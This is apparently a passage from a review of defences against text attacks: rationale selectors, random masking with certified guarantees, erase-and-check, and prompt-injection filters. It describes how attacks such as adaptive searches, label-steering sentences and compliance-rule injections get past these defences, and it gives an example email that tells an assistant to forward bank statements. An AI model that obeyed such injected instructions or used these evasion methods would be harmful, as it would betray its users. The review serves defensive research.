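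Chen and colleagues chose attacks that add text because a rationale model can only ignore parts of its input. They left out texts edited just enough to change the correct label, since the predictor might not be able to reason about the edit even if the selector selected it. They also left out gradient-based attacks, which they expected to break every model.

Zhang and colleagues tested only AddSent and write that adapting their method to deleted or altered tokens would take "non-trivial work". They suggest turning the selector into a more general "defender" that could also detect gaps and fill them with generated text, perhaps training it against a second network that produces attacks. The predictor would then no longer rely only on words from the input, so errors in the generated text could also mislead it.

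Some edits change every word, so a mask has no clean words to keep. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attacked Laya, a classifier with 421 million parameters built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. When they inserted an invisible character after every visible one, a fine-tuned version of Laya lost 72% of its right answers, although a person would notice no difference. Deleting the invisible characters would restore the text, but doing so rewrites the input instead of selecting from it.

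### AT-BMC: rationales without a mask

Li, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, did test word substitution on a model that produces rationales. Their model, AT-BMC, learns the label $y$ and the human-marked evidence $e$ together:

$$\log p(y, e \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(e \mid y, x).$$

The first term is an ordinary classifier that uses the whole text $x$. The second then marks the evidence, given the label. Both share one BERT network, but the rationale never limits what the classifier receives, so a word outside the rationale can still change the label. Any robustness AT-BMC has must therefore come from something other than masking.

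The most likely source is the "AT" in the name, adversarial training, which takes two forms here. One adds copies of the training texts with different names, places and numbers, always outside the marked evidence. The other makes small changes to the word vectors, as in the experiments that raised AddSent scores by only a few points. Training of this kind suits substitution attacks much better. AddSent exploits models that are too stable, whereas replacing a word with a synonym exploits models that are too sensitive. ("BMC" stands for boundary match constraint, which helps the model find where a piece of evidence starts and ends.)

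Li and colleagues attacked 100 film reviews with three methods. TextFooler and PWWS replace influential words with near synonyms, and TextBugger also alters characters within words. The table gives accuracy under attack. The middle column shows results for an earlier model by Pruthi and co-workers, which also predicts a label and then extracts evidence for it, but without adversarial training.

| Attack | BERT | Earlier joint model | AT-BMC |
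|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1% | 9% | 22% |
| TextBugger | 9% | 31% | 38% |
| PWWS | 3% | 4% | 38% |

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to adversarial training. AT-BMC's large lead over the earlier joint model under PWWS supports this, but they didn't attack a version of AT-BMC without adversarial training, which would have tested it directly. Under TextBugger, the lead is 7 points, which is about the standard error of the difference with only 100 reviews, so it could easily be chance.

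The attacks also had to change more of the text to succeed against AT-BMC. TextFooler changed 24% of the words, compared with 10% for BERT, and PWWS changed 17% compared with 6%. TextBugger changed 42%. The original label may no longer fit a review after changes on that scale, and Li and colleagues don't report asking people to check.

### An inconsistency in the success rates

The headline result for AT-BMC is a fall in the attack success rate, which under PWWS drops from 96.67% for BERT to 26.92%. This rate is the share of correctly classified reviews that the attack turns into mistakes. If a model classifies $n$ of the 100 reviews correctly before the attack and $a$ afterwards, the success rate is

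$$s = \frac{n-a}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{a}{1-s}.$$

For BERT under PWWS, this gives $n = 3/(1-0.9667) \approx 90$. The other two attacks also give 90, which matches BERT's reported test accuracy of 90%. For AT-BMC, the results are

$$\text{TextFooler: } \frac{22}{1-0.5769} \approx 52, \qquad \text{TextBugger and PWWS: } \frac{38}{1-0.2692} \approx 52.$$

The printed figures imply that AT-BMC classified only 52 of the 100 reviews correctly before any attack, even though its reported test accuracy is 94%. This is an inference from the table, and Li and colleagues don't mention it. The figures for the three attacks give such similar results that rounding can't be the cause.

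The difference matters because 52% is about the accuracy of guessing between two labels. A classifier that gave every review the more common label would get at least half of them right, and its attack success rate would be zero even though it ignored the text. If something went wrong in the test, such as a mismatch in how the reviews were prepared, a low attack success rate might partly reflect a classifier that was hardly responding to the text.

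Alternatively, the accuracies under attack may be right and the success rates wrong. If AT-BMC classified 94 reviews correctly before the attacks, the success rates would be 77% for TextFooler and 60% for the other two attacks. The fall under PWWS would be 37 points instead of 70. That would still be a clear improvement over BERT, but most attacks would succeed.

### Inserted words that move the rationale

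Zhang, Kong and colleagues attacked the selector directly. Their attack, UAT2E, inserts words that change the rationale while leaving the prediction as it was. They ran 200 tests, covering every combination of:

- five rationale models: VIB, SPECTRA, FR, DR and the 2016 design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola;
- five datasets: FEVER, MultiRC, Beer, Hotel and a set of film reviews;
- BERT or a small recurrent network;
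- training with or without human-marked evidence;
- two goals for the attack, which were to make the selector abandon its original choice or to make it choose only the inserted words.

The attacker had full access to the model. In the main tests, the attack added the same 25 tokens, spread over five places, to every text in a dataset.

Rationales changed considerably in all five models, with selectors moving from the evidence to the inserted words or other meaningless tokens. In the 2016 design, the selector degenerated on 57% of the affected beer reviews, choosing tokens such as commas and full stops. In 48% of the affected reviews for DR, the selector chose words about aspects of the beer other than its appearance. A selector that works well on ordinary text may therefore still degenerate when an attacker adds certain words.

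Neither BERT nor human evidence prevented this. With either, the selector started with better rationales but lost more points of gold rationale F1 under attack. BERT's relative loss was smaller, however, so whether it is more fragile depends on the measure. Zhang, Kong and colleagues suggest that a selector which recognises evidence well also gives the attacker more accurate information about which words to insert.

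They also tried adversarial training, using the altered film reviews and MultiRC passages that Li and colleagues had made for AT-BMC. It didn't make the rationales significantly more stable, and the recurrent network did worse on film reviews. But those examples have changed names and numbers rather than inserted text, and a selector can't learn from them which tokens to reject. The result doesn't show how a selector trained with attack-token supervision would respond.

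Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. Zhang, Kong and colleagues used one model to find words that changed its rationales, then inserted those words into texts for another model. The second model's rationales also changed, though somewhat less, and its selector was less likely to choose the inserted words. On film reviews and MultiRC, inserted words had the greatest effect near the end of the document, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacks on FEVER and SQuAD did more harm at the start.

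### What a changed rationale means for accuracy

Accuracy stayed nearly constant in these tests because the attack was designed to preserve it. Zhang, Kong and colleagues penalised any change in the predictions when choosing the words, and they measured the rationales only on inputs whose prediction hadn't changed. The stable accuracy is therefore no evidence that the models would resist an attack meant to change their predictions.

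A comparison on beer reviews shows how different the two kinds of attack are. Both rows are for SPECTRA, and the hand-written sentences follow Chen and colleagues' templates.

| Inserted text | Accuracy | Gold rationale F1 | Attack capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT2E | 91.67 → 91.13 | 38.56 → 26.94 | 51.13% |
| Hand-written sentences | 91.07 → 76.92 | 38.30 → 37.04 | 14.91% |

The selector lets through more than three times as much of the UAT2E text as of the hand-written sentences, yet the UAT2E text lowers accuracy by only half a point. The hand-written sentences lower it by 14 points, though they barely change the agreement with human evidence. An attack capture rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which text got through.

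SPECTRA's loss of 14 points is also more than twice the 5.7 points that Chen and colleagues found with the same model and kind of attack. Robustness can therefore vary a lot between implementations.

UAT2E shows that inserted text can control what the selector chooses. This is one of two ways an attack can lower accuracy, since the predictor may lose the evidence even when the mask hides the attack. An attacker who wanted wrong answers would have more choice of words than UAT2E, whose insertions must preserve the prediction. How much accuracy would fall is unknown. The predictor can often do without the marked evidence, as it did here.

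Fixing the mask after training stops an attacker from moving it. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, do this for tables of security data, such as measurements of suspicious websites. Their model learns several masks and applies the same ones to every input, so an attack can't change which columns they select. This wouldn't work for text, because a word position, unlike a column, doesn't have the same meaning in every input.

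A fixed mask also can't restore altered values. On the phishing data, gradient-based attacks that made only small changes to the values succeeded on 5.75% of inputs, but the strongest attack succeeded on 52.15%, compared with 84.15% against a comparable model without such masks. The masked model's explanations remained more stable than those of LIME, a common method for explaining a classifier afterwards, but Shreekumar and colleagues say that this doesn't establish robustness to adaptive attacks on explanations.

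### Why fixed attacks are not enough

AddSent dates from 2017, five years before the two main studies, and takes no account of selectors. A selector that scores well against it can handle AddSent, but an attacker who knows about the selector will use that knowledge to try something else, which is called an adaptive attack. In computer security, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a defence counts as robust only if the strongest human attackers, with plenty of computing power, can't reliably get past it.

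Experience with other defences supports this standard. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few defences have withstood adaptive attacks and that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper when they warn against overstating their own results.

A yes-or-no mask can make a model look more robust than it is, because the mask's derivative is zero almost everywhere. An ordinary gradient-based attack gets no information about how a word affects the selection, and may fail for that reason alone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that make gradient-based attacks fail without removing the model's weaknesses. New attacks designed for such defences got past seven of the nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year.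 An attacker could avoid the zero derivatives by using a soft mask like the one in training, where the derivatives are informative.

However, attackers who can try many texts don't need derivatives. Khan and P measured this on Laya. They sorted their attacks into families, designed defences using some families and tested those defences on the others. Most of the text attacks name the label the attacker wants, as in "Our senior reviewer already checked this ticket and confirmed it is neutral."

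Their first defence was a hand-written program that cleans the text. It reduced the success of the attacks it was designed for by 72%, but that of new sentence attacks by only 27%. The second, adversarial data augmentation, did much better. New sentence attacks succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 33% for a control model trained on the same number of unaltered examples. Attacks on individual characters still succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 25% for the control.

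Khan and P then let the attacker try 34 new strings on each text and keep the most effective one:

| Defence | Average string | Best of 34 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Text-cleaning program | 18% | 84% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 5% | 58% |

A simple calculation shows why the increase is so large. If each string succeeded independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one of 34 would succeed is

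$$1 - 0.95^{34} \approx 83\%.$$

The actual figure is lower because the strings tend to succeed on the same texts. Even so, an average success rate of 5% offers little protection against an attacker who can see the model's output and keep trying. Khan and P used synthetic texts and attacks quite unlike AddSent, so their percentages may not apply to a selector.

AddSent includes a mild version of this search because, unlike AddOneSent, it keeps the most harmful of up to five wordings. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on SQuAD, an ordinary BERT model scored 8.4 points lower under AddSent than under AddOneSent. With attack-token supervision, the difference was 1.0 point. This is encouraging if they scored AddSent in the original way, but five versions of one sentence give an attacker far less choice than 34 different strings.

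### Adaptive tests of related defences

Nobody seems to have run an adaptive attack on a rationale selector trained to reject inserted text. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), which presents a newer rationale model for BERT-like networks, leaves robustness to attacks for future work. A suitable test would let the attacker choose the wording and position of each inserted sentence based on the model's output. Some attacks should try to lower the score of the real evidence instead of getting the inserted sentence past the selector.

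The closest existing test is on a prompt injection detector that Zhong and colleagues trained on token labels much like those in attack-token supervision. They report that the detector was robust to adaptive attackers who knew about the defence, whether or not those attackers had access to the gradients of the whole system.

Similar defences have often failed independent tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one study in which attacks got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and another in which they got past all eight defences tested. Other researchers found attack strings that evade detectors based on a language model's internal activations. Zhong and colleagues' detector uses attention rather than activations, but it also depends on signals from inside the model it protects, so an independent test would be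 valuable.

*MINE* (2026), a filter that needs no training, removes suspicious passages from SQuAD paragraphs before a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answers the question. It did well in an adaptive test by its own developers, in which the attacker knew the algorithm and its settings. The attacker planted two passages on the paragraph's topic, one at each end, in case the filter caught only one. The attack succeeded on 4.76% of inputs, and accuracy was 85.45%. With longer documents, the success rate rose to 23.20% and accuracy fell to 65.13%. The attacker used a single design and did not search for the best text for each input, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

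Training on attacks can help against stronger ones, at least in detecting malicious instructions. The detector in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) performed clearly worse under adaptive attacks until its developers also trained it on attacks paraphrased by a language model. This training could bring the success rate of adaptive attacks below 10% on two benchmarks, even though those attacks were far stronger than the paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues trained their selectors only on sentences generated from a fixed set of rules, so training on paraphrases of those sentences would be a simple next experiment.

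## Other defences that remove or mask part of the input

A selector has to learn which words to hide. Some other defences hide words at random and take a vote, or try every possible deletion. Others delete text that looks unlikely or contains instructions to an AI system. Voting and exhaustive deletion can come with a mathematical guarantee, which selectors lack.

### Random masking with a vote

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced a method called RanMASK:

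1. Make many copies of the text, and in each one replace a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with BERT's [MASK] placeholder.
2. Classify every copy with a BERT-style classifier trained on texts masked in the same way.
3. Return the label that the most copies receive.

They use 1,000 copies for a prediction, or 100 when testing attacks. Rusert and Srinivasan (*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, 2022) proposed a similar method, Sample Shielding, which needs no retraining. It takes 100 random samples of the text, each containing 30% of the words or sentences, and runs the existing classifier on them.

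Suppose a document of 100 words and ten sentences includes the seven-word attack sentence "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998". If each copy keeps $k$ random words, the share of copies with no trace of the attack is

$$\binom{93}{k}\Big/\binom{100}{k},$$

which is 47% for $k = 10$. But random masking hides the real evidence just as readily. To refute the claim that Bayern was founded in 2000, a copy needs at least "founded" and "1900" from the genuine sentence:

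| Each copy keeps | Copies with none of the attack | Copies with "founded" and "1900" |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 words | 0.01% | 49% |
| 30 of 100 words | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 10 of 100 words | 47% | 0.9% |
| 3 of 10 sentences | 70% | 30% |

Sampling whole sentences is the best of these options, but even then only 23% of the copies include the evidence but not the attack. Voting therefore seems poorly suited to fact-checking.

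This defence works better when the evidence is spread through the text, as in a review that praises a film in ten places. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of the copies without attack words and 40% of the others. If 47% of the copies contain no attack words, about 63% of all copies are labelled correctly, and with 1,000 copies the majority vote is almost certainly right. If nearly all the copies contain attack words, the majority vote is wrong.

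The share of words that Zeng and colleagues could mask depended on the task. On AG News, a set of short news texts to sort by topic, a RoBERTa model with 90% of the words masked still classified 91.1% of clean texts correctly. On SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, accuracy at the same rate was 49.6%, because most masked copies lose the few words that express an opinion. The task closest to fact-checking was SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They masked only 15% of the words there, and at that rate about two masked copies in a million would hide all seven words of the attack sentence.

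Neither study tested inserted sentences. Their attacks replace words or alter characters, and some of the measured robustness arises because voting hides information from the attacker. With only 5% of the words masked, most changed words stay visible, yet a BERT version of RanMASK scored 68.6% on AG News under TextFooler. Accuracy fell to 13.2% when the model averaged the copies' scores instead of counting votes, which let the attacker see the effect of each change. At a masking rate of 90%, accuracy was 51.9% with voting and 47.3% with averaging, so most of that protection does not seem to depend on hiding information.

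Sample Shielding benefits from chance in a similar way. Rusert and Srinivasan let the attacker prepare each text on a private copy of the shielded classifier and then submit it once. Under TextFooler, BERT classified 80% of the submitted film reviews correctly, compared with 18% on the attacker's copy when the attack finished. The attack had often found a text that fooled the classifier on one random draw but not on the next. An attacker who tested each text on several draws might do better.

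### How many words a guarantee can cover

Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ words of a text of $h$ words, and each copy keeps $k$ words. A copy that keeps none of the replaced words is identical to a copy of the original, so it gets the same label. The correct label can therefore lose at most the share of copies that keep one or more replaced words:

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

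If the correct label had a share $p$ of the votes on the original text and $p - \Delta > \tfrac12$, it keeps its majority whatever the new words are.

For a text of 43 words, about the average for AG News, a masking rate of 90% leaves 4 words. With $p = 0.95$ and five replaced words, $\Delta$ is 0.40, so the correct label keeps at least 55% of the votes. With six, $\Delta$ is 0.46 and the bound drops to 49%, less than a majority, so the guarantee covers at most five replaced words. In practice, $p$ is an estimate from 5,000 masked copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, usually 95%.

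Zeng and colleagues use a slightly looser condition, $p - \beta\Delta > \tfrac12$, where $\beta$ is the share of correct labels among the copies of the original text that keep a word the attacker will replace. They set $\beta$ to $p$, which is about right for randomly chosen words, but $\beta$ may be higher if the attacker chooses the words that the classifier relies on most. In the example, setting $\beta$ to $p$ extends the guarantee from five words to six, but only $\beta = 1$ is safe against every choice of words.

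One masking defence guarantees that replacing up to five words won't change the prediction for more than half of the AG News texts. For SST-2, the guarantee covers two words for more than half of the texts, but this requires masking at least 70% of the words, which lowers clean accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids these guarantees. Masking preserves the length of a text, so no masked copy of the longer text can match a masked copy of the original. CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them. If it deletes each word with probability $q$ and the attacker has inserted $r$ words, a share $q^r$ of the copies contain none of the inserted words and look just like copies of the original.

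Let $m$ be the lead of the winning label over the runner-up, as a share of the votes. The label is safe against any mixture of $r$ inserted, deleted or replaced words if

$$q^r > 1 - \frac{m}{2}.$$

Since $m$ can't exceed 1, $q^r$ must be more than one half. With a deletion rate of 90%, $0.9^6$ is 0.53 and $0.9^7$ is 0.48, so the guarantee covers at most six words, even if the vote is unanimous. The Leverkusen sentence has seven words, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A deletion rate of 95% raises the limit to 13 words but leaves only a twentieth of the text in each copy.

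The median guarantee in the CERT-ED experiments was two words for news topics and film reviews, six for spam and one set of unreliable news articles, and eight for another set with longer articles. *AdaptDel*, by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), improves on this by deleting more words from longer texts, which can usually still be classified without them. It raised the median number of altered texts that the guarantee covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional word in the guarantee multiplies this number by a million or more, so a gain of that size is probably four or five words.

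For attackers who can only insert words, CERT-ED can also check the text it receives. If $q^r > 1 - m$ for that text, removing any $r$ inserted words would leave the label unchanged. For example, at a deletion rate $q$ of 90%, a lead $m$ of 53 percentage points means that a seven-word insertion can't have changed the label. The check identifies labels that don't depend on an attack, but it doesn't stop attacks from succeeding.

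Huang and colleagues also ran an attack that inserts individual words, BAE-I. The table gives accuracy under this attack, with a masking or deletion rate of 90%:

| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 58.5 | 79.6 | 78.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 28.1 | 81.9 | 71.1 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 80.1 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
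| SatNews (unreliable news) | 58.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 |

RanMASK does better than CERT-ED on three of the five datasets, even though it has no guarantee against insertions. However, the test was harder for CERT-ED. Each attack had ten minutes and counted as failed if it ran out of time. CERT-ED runs about three times as fast as RanMASK, so the attacker could try more texts against it.

### Trying every deletion

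*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which tries every candidate mask instead of learning which one removes the inserted text. The method protects a filter that blocks harmful requests to a language model. It deletes each continuous stretch of up to $d$ tokens in turn, runs the filter on each shortened version, and blocks the request if the filter marks any version as harmful.

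If the attacker inserted one block of at most $d$ tokens, one of the versions is the original request. The guarantee is then as good as the filter's accuracy on clean harmful requests, which was 100% for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and 92% for Llama 2. When the method checked only for up to 20 tokens added at the end, it still accepted 98% of the safe requests with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2.

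The number of versions grows with the length of the text times $d$. Checking a 336-token FEVER document for an attack of up to ten tokens would take about 3,400 runs, and checking for two separate insertions would take more than 11 million.

The method also relies on attackers wanting only to make a harmful request look safe. In fact-checking, they may want either label. A model that answered "refuted" whenever any shortened version looked refuted would be easy to mislead, since one false sentence could make a true claim look refuted. Deleting part of the evidence might have the same effect on clean documents.

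### Filters for unlikely or out-of-place text

Random masking is equally likely to mask any word. Zeng and colleagues also tried masking words more often when a BERT language model gave them a low probability in context, since an attacker's replacements may fit less well than the original words. On SST-2, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%, and under DeepWordBug, which misspells words, from 27.5% to 41.7%. Accuracy on clean sentences fell by about 2 points.

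Other filters look for passages with high perplexity, which are passages that a language model rates as improbable. Kumar and colleagues note that these filters rely on the gibberish that some attacks produce, and that natural-looking attacks get past them. A perplexity filter would probably catch AddAny's ungrammatical word lists. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) classes AddSent with the attacks that insert grammatical sentences, so it is harder to catch.

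In the Leverkusen sentence, the invented club name may stand out, but "was founded in" won't, and sentences that people have rewritten contain fewer oddities. Genuine names and dates are also hard to predict, so a filter strict enough to delete "1998" would probably delete "1900" too. If the language model is also given the claim, it may even assign the attack sentence a higher probability than the genuine text, because the attack sentence repeats the claim's wording.

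A filter can also remove whole sentences. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes one that compares each sentence of a document with the user's instruction and removes those that are incompatible. It also uses this incompatibility as evidence against neighbouring sentences, in order to remove the whole inserted passage. The filter needs no task-specific training, but it would probably keep AddSent's sentences because they are written to match the question.

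### Filters that strip instructions from documents

Most recent work on deleting inserted text concerns prompt injection. *PISanitizer* (2025) says such a filter should remove the attack, take little time and not harm clean text. Like attack-token supervision, the taggers by Das and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues learn from token labels and pass on the text they don't delete.

The main difference from a prompt injection filter is that Zhang and colleagues train the predictor together with the selector, so the predictor can adapt to masked text and to whatever the selector misses. A prompt injection filter runs in front of a language model that someone else has trained. The filter is therefore easy to add to an existing system, but the language model gets no training on the filter's mistakes.

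CommandSans, the instruction tagger by Das and colleagues, removes instructions aimed at AI systems but leaves those meant for people. If an email asks John to post his application and also tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements, it should delete only the second instruction. GPT-4 labelled the training data, and a manual check of 100 examples per run found errors in fewer than 5% on average.

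On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on AI agents, CommandSans removed 95% of the injected tokens with GPT-4o as the agent and 97% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tagger trained to label the attacks themselves removed 79% and 89%, respectively.

Adding attacks to CommandSans's training data, along with random characters and HTML tags for variety, cut the attack success rate on InjecAgent from 29.1% to 4.6% but raised it on BIPIA from 13.8% to 26.5%.

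The effect on clean text is less clear. Das and colleagues report no significant loss on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Their percentages imply that GPT-4o solved 67 tasks without the filter and 72 with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 86 to 82 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77 to 66. Chance could explain much of this, but a loss of 11 tasks is large enough to justify a second test. On another benchmark, 82% of the texts were identical to the original after CommandSans removed the injection, so the other 18% had lost genuine words or still contained part of the attack. *PARSE* suggests, without testing this, that such a tagger might also delete ordinary legal or financial wording, such as "shall".

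Other filters work on larger units or rewrite the text:

- *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) trains a language model to copy a document without the injection. Early versions sometimes invented the rest of the document after deleting the attack, which a mask can't do.
- *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules and no model. When it finds a clause that addresses the AI agent, it removes everything from there to the end of the tool's output, including any genuine text.
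- *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) compares a language model, keyword rules and a BERT classifier that drops whole paragraphs, using 17 kinds of injection. Filtering made models follow fewer injected instructions and kept most of the legitimate text.

Filters that look for commands can miss harmful text in other forms. In a test with human attackers, one injection got past CommandSans by presenting its instructions as a third party's compliance rules. On BIPIA's programming questions, CommandSans deleted the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. *SPILLWAY* has one rule against false statements, which removes claims that a payee's bank account has changed. This rule works because its developers knew which false statement to look for, which a fact-checker can't know in advance.

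### Knowledge, cost and clean accuracy

The ranges below come from different datasets, so they don't rank the methods. The RanMASK figures are from the CERT-ED experiments.

| Defence | Knowledge of the attack | Model runs per text | Guarantee | Change on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-token supervision | Examples with every inserted token labelled | 2 | None | −1.1 to +2.6 points |
| RanMASK | None | 1,000 | Replaced words (median 2 to 7) | −6.6 to −0.4 points |
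| CERT-ED | None | 1,000 | Inserted, deleted or replaced words (median 2 to 8) | −5.2 to −0.2 points |
| Sample Shielding with BERT | None | 100 | None | −6.5 to +0.2 points |
| Erase-and-check | Maximum length of the insertion | Up to text length × maximum length | Inserted text up to that length | 2% to 3% of safe requests blocked |
| CommandSans without attacks in training | None, but it only targets instructions | 1, plus the language model | None | −11.3 to +5.2 points in tasks solved |

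Calculating a guarantee for a particular text with RanMASK or CERT-ED takes another 4,000 to 5,000 runs. Even without a guarantee, each prediction needs hundreds of times as many runs as a rationale model, although CERT-ED runs on copies much shorter than the original text.

RanMASK and CERT-ED have been given the same tests, as have CommandSans and the tagger trained on attack labels. Rusert and Srinivasan's comparison of Sample Shielding with RanMASK is only rough because it uses published scores on different samples of text. When TextFooler attacked the defence directly, BERT scored 48% with Sample Shielding and 38% with RanMASK on AG News, but 18% with Sample Shielding and 22% with RanMASK on film reviews.

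None of these studies compares its defence with a rationale selector on the same data, and none reports a score under AddSent. The tasks used to test the two approaches also favour different methods. RanMASK and Sample Shielding did best on news topics and whole-review sentiment, where many words point to the same label. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used questions, factual claims and reviews of a single aspect, where one or two sentences may hold all the evidence, so most random copies would lose it.
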